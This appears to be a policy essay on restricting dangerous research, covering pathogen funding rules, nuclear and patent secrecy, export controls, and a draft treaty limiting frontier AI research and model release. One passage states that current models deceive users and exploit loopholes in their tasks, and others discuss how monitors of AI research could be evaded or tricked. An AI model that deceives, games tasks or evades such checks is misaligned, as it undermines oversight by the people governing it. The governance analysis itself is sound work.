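The list of results is broad, so much depends on the condition about serious harm. Adapting a human virus to infect mice is an ordinary step in vaccine research, but it changes the range of hosts, so whether the government may fund it depends on what consequences a reviewer imagines. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the medical benefit, which is hard to reconcile with a flat ban. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says the policy could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

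There is already some evidence that these restrictions do harm. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remained on hold after the new policy came out, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but forbade its members to look for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers quoted in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) consider this contrary to the network's purpose.

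The ban also leaves large gaps. A company or foundation that takes no federal money may do any of this research. A university with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the government only encourages it ("strongly") to stop the work and does not require it to. The policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution that officials have listed as a concern. The government concedes that a full ban would need a new law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would create an independent board, but the board's power would again be over federal funding.

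Screening by DNA suppliers offers a partial way around this limit. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, notes that federal grant holders must buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers by July 2027. The title of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* suggests that this rule also depends on federal funding. But a supplier that screens orders to keep its university customers may well screen all its other orders too.

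### Review before publication: the two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately created H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals, and sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never recommended such a cut before, and the researchers and journals were free to refuse.

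The following March the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Members gave several reasons. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, and most members no longer thought the data would directly help someone cause harm. They had also heard evidence that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. And the government had found no practical way to send the details only to people who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

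Restricting the details would have been difficult even if the board had not changed its mind about the danger. Hundreds of laboratories and health agencies had a legitimate use for them, and a secret shared that widely would probably have leaked. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board saw the paper. Reviewers who first see a project when it is finished can delay it by a few months, but by then the researchers already know how to do the work.

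Even so, the dispute led about 40 leading flu researchers to announce a 60-day halt to this kind of work in January 2012. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the halt lasted until January 2013. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript to an American journal. He obtained one but challenged the requirement in court. In 2015 an appeals court annulled the decision on procedural grounds, without settling whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper.

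In the 1980s, many American cryptographers voluntarily agreed to send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, for review before publication. The agency rarely objected. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, but somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### Secrecy: nuclear data and the *Progressive* case

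The 1946 law that gave the American government ownership of fissile material also gave it control of nuclear knowledge. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their material is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it, even if it is an idea that a private citizen has at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "classified at birth". The Department of Energy now decides what to release.

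Officials have seldom used this power against private inventors. In the best-known case, in 2001, the department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed with private money. Silex's method is a version of the technology that Bostrom would like states to slow down. Most of the harm to science came earlier. Research on fusion power, for example, stayed secret until 1958, so American, British and Soviet physicists spent years repeating one another's mistakes.

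Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on the American design. A new nuclear state might not have needed spies. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, though they did not have to obtain the plutonium.

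In 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren stopped publication. Warren acknowledged that this was a prior restraint but reasoned that delaying the article by mistake would harm free speech, while allowing it by mistake might contribute to nuclear war.

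The order failed within six months. Other people began looking for the same information, and the government found that it had mistakenly left classified reports on the open shelves of a Los Alamos library. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the law on born-secret information is constitutional. The government had also made matters worse by fighting Morland's article in court, because doing so confirmed that the article was broadly right.

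### Patent secrecy orders

The US government can also impose secrecy on inventions submitted for patents. The patent office sends sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency's head decides that publication would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret (Federal Register, 2025). In peacetime an order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The maximum penalty for deliberate disclosure is two years in prison and a $10,000 fine (Sierra IP Law, *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*).

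The table uses patent office figures from FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* for the years up to 2024. The 2025 figures come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a 2024 online article that its publisher has since updated, and from a video, *Your patent sucks*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
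| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so the 2025 orders affected roughly one in 5,900. The number of orders was unusually large in 2024, and the Navy and Air Force requested most of them. Many orders cover inventions that the government paid for, and the owners of those inventions expected secrecy. The orders are harder on the few private inventors, who can claim compensation but must prove a loss on something they were never allowed to show a customer. In Constant v. United States, a court accepted that lost financing and licences could justify a claim, but it awarded nothing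 because the evidence was speculative.

FAS asked whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had later received a patent, and the patent office had no record of one. The system appears effective at keeping applications secret, but a secrecy order does not stop a foreign inventor from having the same idea, and it does not cover an American who publishes without applying for a patent.

### Export law applied to knowledge

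Under American export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in Texas may need a licence before explaining a production process to an Iranian colleague. The Commerce Department grants the licences, or the State Department for military technology, but the employer or university must recognise when it needs one. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired professor in Tennessee, of exporting military data, partly because he had let Chinese and Iranian students work on an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

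Such a rule would paralyse universities if it applied to all research. In 1982 scientists withdrew about 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department warned that presenting them to foreigners might break export law. Ronald Reagan's government settled the resulting argument in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and officials should classify any work that national security requires them to control. Export regulations contain a similar exemption. A university loses it by agreeing to let a sponsor block publication, and it does not cover controlled equipment or confidential information that a company supplies.

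The exemption limits the damage to science by leaving a large gap in the controls. A university can publish a discovery for anyone in Tehran to read, even if it is similar to the process that the Texan company cannot freely explain to a single Iranian. The officials who wrote the directive accepted this because they thought open research helped the United States more than it helped its rivals.

Encryption was the hardest case, because the government classed encryption software as a munition until 1996 and still required export licences after that. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and the paper describing it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued them in 1995. A district court held that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full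 court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. A judge dismissed the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code mainly performs a function. In April 2000 an appeals court disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back so the lower court could consider the relaxed rules. Lawyers often overstate the two cases by citing them as proof that the government cannot restrict code. Bernstein's victory has no force as precedent, and the appeals court in Junger's case accepted that a strong enough national security interest could justify limits.

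The licensing rules had failed in practice well before the courts ruled. They exempted printed books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe legally scanned a paper copy of the source code of PGP, an encryption program, and rebuilt it. The rules also led American companies to sell deliberately weak encryption abroad. Many websites still supported it in 2015, 15 years after the government gave up the rules, when researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using it. The rules therefore made ordinary users, including Americans, less secure throughout those 15 years.

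### Why some restrictions held

| Research | Who could do it | Who paid | Scarce input | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene splicing, 1974–75 | A small community of molecular biologists | Mostly public agencies | Enzymes that few laboratories could make | Held for the seven months intended |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | A few dozen laboratories | Mostly public agencies | Virus samples and high-security laboratories | Held for a year |
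| Nuclear weapon design | Trained physicists, in growing numbers | Governments | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Ideas leaked within years; few states built weapons |
| Encryption, 1990s | Anyone who could program | Companies, universities and volunteers | None | Failed |

The two halts that scientists chose themselves held best, but they were short, and the scientists could expect to resume their work. A researcher loses much less by pausing for six months than by giving up a career. The scientists also shared a fear of what might go wrong, whereas most academic cryptographers thought their work made people safer. Both halts would have been harder to keep if a few companies could have earned billions by ignoring them.

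Officials can quickly stop publicly funded research by withholding money, as they did in 2014 and 2025, without proving that anyone broke the law. This power weakens as private money replaces grants. Scarce materials remain a barrier for longer. The nuclear record supports restricting plutonium more strongly than restricting design information, because the Livermore physicists worked out a weapon design much more easily than a government would obtain plutonium.

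Secrecy also works only until somebody else makes the discovery. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption by 1974 and told no one outside the intelligence community. The technique lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and American academics published their own versions between 1976 and 1978. Nobody benefited from the lead in that case, but a few years can matter a great deal if a government uses them to develop a defence. The historical record probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because it leaves out discoveries that stayed secret.

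Anyone drafting a research ban should therefore find out how many people can do the work, who pays them and which of the things they need are hard to buy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) begins with much the same questions, about the number of experts and the computing power they need.

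## Restricting AI research

A limit on chips weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the chip limit in their draft agreement with a ban on some AI research. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a long halt would fail without such restrictions.

They worry about sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady yearly improvement. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. When progress is steady, governments can see their limits becoming outdated, but a jump might come without warning. An entirely different approach to AI might also need so little compute that the chip limit would hardly matter.

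Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A government can confiscate a chip, but it cannot make people forget a method.

### Would a chip limit fail on its own?

The MIT study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most efficiency gains depend on scale, which suggests that a chip limit would hold back algorithmic progress too. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same score. They concluded that improvements at small scale made training less than 100 times more efficient, or at most 1.5 times more efficient each year.

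Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with transformers. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms help only while compute keeps growing, and models soon stop improving once compute stops growing.

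This is good evidence against the claim that chip limits would fail within a few years, but it has weaknesses. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the results for large models are extrapolations. The draft agreement also allows training runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and a developer at that level could already use many of the methods that work better at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a long-lasting limit on compute might also lead researchers to look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

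*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps reconcile the two views. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithms shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the compute needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000, so a chip limit would slow the leaders more than those behind them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the related point that export controls delay a restricted country but do not cap what it can eventually do. The delay matters less when the danger begins at a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to guide a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon.

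The case for restricting research is therefore strong for a halt lasting a decade and fairly weak for one lasting a year.

### How much compute a new idea takes

A chip limit might also stop researchers from making discoveries that require experiments on many chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers could still have made about half of these innovations if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips.

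The table gives five examples. The times assume the speed that Scher and colleagues use for 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under their draft.

| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on 16 H100s | Hardware used, in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits words into reusable fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 minutes | 0.02 |
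| Transformer, 2017 | Basic design of most language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 minutes | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 hours | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Reduces time spent moving data in memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours | 2.6 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Spreads training across many chips | Negligible | Not applicable | 51 |

ZeRO is the only one of the five that would have needed more than 16 chips. It was one of nine innovations on the list that took almost no computation to develop, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

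These figures leave out failed experiments, the unpublished work of closed companies, and many later tests at full size, which matter because ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one. But researchers with fewer chips would waste fewer of them. The total computation used in experiments also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost none. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, and a chip limit will obstruct research much more than it would have in the past.

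The study implies that American export controls have probably done little to slow Chinese research on algorithms. Its findings also create a problem for inspectors, because Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

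- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it takes;
- methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored sites, or for evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The chip research is on the list partly because a secret data centre is easier to hide if it uses less electricity.

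A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the division review it. Prohibited research would have to stop. The draft does not assign the four kinds to either class, so the article could produce a monitoring system or a near-total ban.

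Governments would also have to avoid helping prohibited research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long so that nobody can evade the ban by splitting a project among countries, for instance by having a company in one country hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third. The text leaves unclear whether a professor could go on teaching methods that are already in textbooks. An exemption for anything published before the agreement would easily settle that.

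The draft permits and encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

Every member would have a representative in the division, which could propose changes to any of these limits. Urgent changes would follow the same 30-day procedure as changes to the compute thresholds. The body would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs large enough to need monitoring could use only techniques on it. The list may be the most practical part of the scheme, because an inspector who finds an unfamiliar method in the code for a training run has evidence of forbidden research without having to find the laboratory.

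Article IX would require each government to set up an agency to explain the rules to people in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports from anyone who makes a forbidden discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview former frontier researchers, and auditors from both countries would work inside some organisations. The draft's model for tracking people's employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

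### Where the definition becomes difficult

Suppose a hospital trains a model to read chest scans with a tenth of the usual compute. If the saving comes from knowledge about lungs, the exemption for applications covers the work. If it comes from a better general method of adjusting a model's weights, the draft restricts the method, because other developers could use it to train language models. The hospital may not know which is true until someone tries the method on a language model, and that experiment would also be restricted. A sensible rule would let the hospital use its model and require a review only before it published the training method.

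Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is a harder case because success often makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-weight model trained without it. Researchers had developed the technique largely for safety, and it then helped make chatbots a commercial success. Article VIII would probably restrict a similar discovery today, since it has no exemption for alignment. This is a serious flaw, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until alignment researchers have years of success behind them. The division could classify such work as controlled, but the text should require this.

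The draft plainly restricts faster data-centre chips, but its definition of an AI chip can also include hardware that people repurpose for AI. A better gaming card might therefore fall under it, as one did under the American export rules of 2023. The restriction on manufacturing advances is broader still, because some of the same processes also make chips for phones. Drafters could narrow it by naming features that distinguish AI chips, such as very large amounts of fast memory.

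### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher assesses 28 mechanisms for making governments confident that others are obeying a research ban. Five, including all three in the last row of the table, help prevent violations but would not normally count as verification.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations | Investigators may not know whom to look for |
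| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, review of research plans and papers | Staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, screening of what users ask models to do | Hidden chips escape |
| Spread of capabilities | 3 | Preventing the creation or spread of models that can do AI research, guarding algorithms and data | Small secrets leak easily |

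The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher considers it plausible that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. One hundred interviewers who each saw one person per working day could question 5,000 people in ten weeks, but would need nearly three years to question 70,000.

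Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A drop that large seems more plausible for companies, which need investors and customers, than for a government that has decided to cheat.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are probably the best way to find a covert project. The American securities regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalties, so other states would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants' families. For declared organisations, Scher favours automated checks that show human inspectors only suspicious material, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the software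 had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem in the survey. A hidden team could use one to test ideas and to run AI models that propose more, and no check on declared chips would detect either activity. The team would have more trouble using what it learned, because training a large model would require either a great many hidden chips or a monitored cluster, where reviewers could notice the new method.

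### When AI does the research

Counting experts becomes less useful as AI takes over their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence so far. METR spent 11 weeks on it and had access to internal data. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

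Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said in a stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

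Data from OpenAI are harder to interpret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026) found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. One possible cause is automated research. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary one. OpenAI may have combined two years of human research in one model in March, then scaled up pretraining after long failing to do so. This explanation is plausible enough that the OpenAI data should count for less than METR's findings.

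Automating AI research would undermine much of Article IX, because officials can interview an engineer or notice that a famous one has changed jobs, but they can't track copies of a model in these ways. Once models can do most of the research, a violator mainly needs chips, so the drafters would have to add rules on running existing models. Companies could screen requests to their models for forbidden research, and Scher points out that close monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. Screening would not catch research done with a capable open-weight model on a hidden server.

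Barnett advises governments to act before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research. METR's evidence suggests that part of that opportunity has already passed. Scher proposes an agreement that limits computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research. However, evaluators cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and a model that is poor at programming would be hard to sell.

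### Arguments against a ban

The UN committee interprets the right to scientific freedom to mean that a government needs an exceptionally good reason to limit what scientists study. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger is extinction and that a narrow ban would do negligible harm outside AI. A court or parliament would also ask whether a milder measure could work. The small experiments in Barnett's 2025 study support Scher and colleagues' case for a ban, but the evidence that many algorithms need scale to be useful supports their critics. A government could best meet the objection by limiting compute first and banning research only on methods that clearly weaken that limit, such as training across hidden sites.

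Critics can also object that a government could use a regime for monitoring scientists to silence them. Scher acknowledges the risk of political repression and of suppressing legitimate work. The draft lets a researcher's own government observe interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but this does not protect the researcher if that government is the threat. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow powers and transparency would help, and add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance. The second point is a poor defence, since existing surveillance does not justify more. Drafters could give researchers a right to a lawyer, limit questions to their work and let an independent court hear complaints.

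A ban could also delay the safety research that is meant to make the ban unnecessary. Anthropic and others hope that AI will help solve alignment, but this would require more capable models than the draft allows. Scher and colleagues consider this approach an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems doing the work might be misaligned. They are right that today's models leave plenty to study, since the models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. But nobody knows whether methods that work on today's models would work on superintelligence.

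The objection about vagueness is the easiest to answer. Scientists cannot easily tell what is criminal from words such as "materially" and "significantly", and an urgent change could make an experiment illegal overnight. The division would answer questions about what is legal, but the draft sets no deadline for its answers and does not protect people who rely on them. Governments could reserve prison for work on a published list of methods and treat written approval as a complete defence.

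### Milder measures

Companies already withhold much of their research for commercial reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Such secrecy can slow the spread of methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability, partly because developers did not share some of their techniques. A law requiring review before publication could extend this secrecy to universities. But a company that made a discovery could go on using it, so the law would favour the companies closest to building dangerous AI and make it harder for outsiders to check those companies' claims.

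Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response from Anthropic, publishes the company's own loss curve and discusses the drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Companies held at a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. The limits would therefore have to cover both stages of training.

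Restrictions on biological data are more precise. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. Anyone with the missing data can try to train an open model on it, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Governments would do better to control the data itself. They cannot recall the many viral genomes already public, but could license access to new and unusually dangerous results, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between people. Scientists already apply for access to sensitive human genetic data. Vaccine researchers would face some delay, which a fixed deadline for decisions could limit.

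Funding rules would be the quickest to introduce, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. A government could refuse grants for research on training across scattered chips and pay for alignment research instead. This would affect universities, which can afford experiments as large as those that produced half of Barnett's innovations, but it would have little effect on the large AI companies, which rely on private money. To influence them, a government could attach the same conditions to its purchases of AI. These conditions would have to cover military contracts too, where the government would be most tempted to make an exception.

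## Controlling the sale and release of dangerous AI

Most product law applies only once somebody offers a product to others. A company may therefore build a dangerous model and use it privately. But regulators can observe sales much more easily than research, because nobody can secretly sell a model to millions of customers.

### Four ways to market a model

"Marketing" can mean four different acts, and they differ most in what a company can do if it later discovers a danger.

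| Act | Example | What the company can still do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling a product | A drone with software that recognises people | Recall it or send an update, if customers cooperate |
| Offering online access | A chatbot that runs on the company's own servers | Refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| Publishing weights | A file that anyone may download | Almost nothing |
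| Advertising | A claim that a model will not help make weapons | Correct the claim |

A law that covered only sales would not apply to published weights, because most developers give them away. The EU AI Act covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge" (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU by any route, including a download, a cloud service or another company's app.

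### Bans, approval and notification

A ban suits a product with almost no legitimate use, such as a service sold for designing nerve agents. Under a ban, officials don't have to assess each sale, and sellers know what is prohibited. Few general-purpose models fit that description, so most proposals borrow from the rules for medicines.

American drug law developed through two disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. No law required such a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law made companies notify the FDA before selling a new drug. If officials did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

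That deadline nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed its release by repeatedly asking for more evidence, until European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Meanwhile, the manufacturer had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors as "trials", which the law barely regulated. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to actively approve a drug before it could be sold, and required evidence that the drug works.

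If a regulator is slow or understaffed, a notification rule lets a product through, while an approval rule keeps it off the market. Approval is safer against a rare catastrophe, but patients also suffer when officials delay a good drug. Approval also requires tests that both the regulator and the company accept. The FDA judges a drug for a particular use, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and its developer may update it every few weeks. No official could certify such a model as safe in general. It is more practical for the regulator to test only whether the model, with its safeguards removed, gives substantial help with a short list of catastrophic acts.

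### Vetted customers

Some dangerous products are useful enough to sell under restrictions rather than ban. Thalidomide returned in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could supply it.

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and if it finds a match, staff check whether the buyer has a good reason to want the sequence. Screening is voluntary in most countries and works unevenly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The suppliers updated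 the software, but some designs still got through. AI companies face the same two problems, since a customer can divide a forbidden task among several companies and a filter trained on known dangers can miss a new one.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess the risk of each arms export. Article 6 forbids a government from authorising a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. Otherwise, under Article 7, the government must assess whether the weapons could help someone commit serious violations of the laws of war or human rights, terrorism or organised crime. It must consider measures that would reduce the danger and refuse the sale if an "overriding" risk remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", so governments can reach the answer they want. In 2019 an English court found that ministers applying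 a similar test had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether its past air strikes in Yemen were unlawful. The government then made the assessment, called the possible violations isolated incidents and resumed licensing in 2020.

A test of this kind could work for an AI company's contract with a foreign police force, since officials could check the force's record, but it would be useless for a chatbot with a hundred million users.

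The treaty also requires its members to regulate brokers, who arrange sales between other parties and may never touch the weapons. It suggests making brokers register or get written authorisation, but leaves the choice to each government. AI has similar middlemen, including cloud platforms and resellers that offer other companies' models. Rules that bind only the developer would let a barred customer buy access from a careless reseller.

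### Liability and truthful advertising

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Companies know more about their models than officials do, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a person injured by defective software does not have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

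Liability gives companies too weak an incentive to prevent catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and the company has $50 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's expected payment is $50 million, a hundredth as much. Legislators can also remove liability. In 2005 Congress shielded American gun manufacturers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns.

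Advertising law requires no new regulator, and it can be used against a company that promises safeguards it does not have. But it gives companies a reason to say little, because a company that promises nothing is hard to accuse of deception. A company that openly calls its model dangerous may also comply with the law. Advertising is more useful as evidence of what a system is for. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its promotional material, so a developer that advertises a hacking tool cannot easily claim to have sold a general assistant.

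### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the act bans, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and reading employees' emotions at work. None of the nine concerns weapons of mass destruction. The newest ban, which applies from December 2026, covers systems that make images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent.

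Its wording would be a good model for a ban on dangerous capabilities. It bars a company from marketing a system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden output. It also bars marketing a system without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get that output without significant technical changes. A drafter could replace the images with instructions for making a virus spread between people, and the rule would cover careless sellers as well as malicious ones. The drafter would also need to specify that cheaply removing an open-weight model's safeguards does not count as a significant change.

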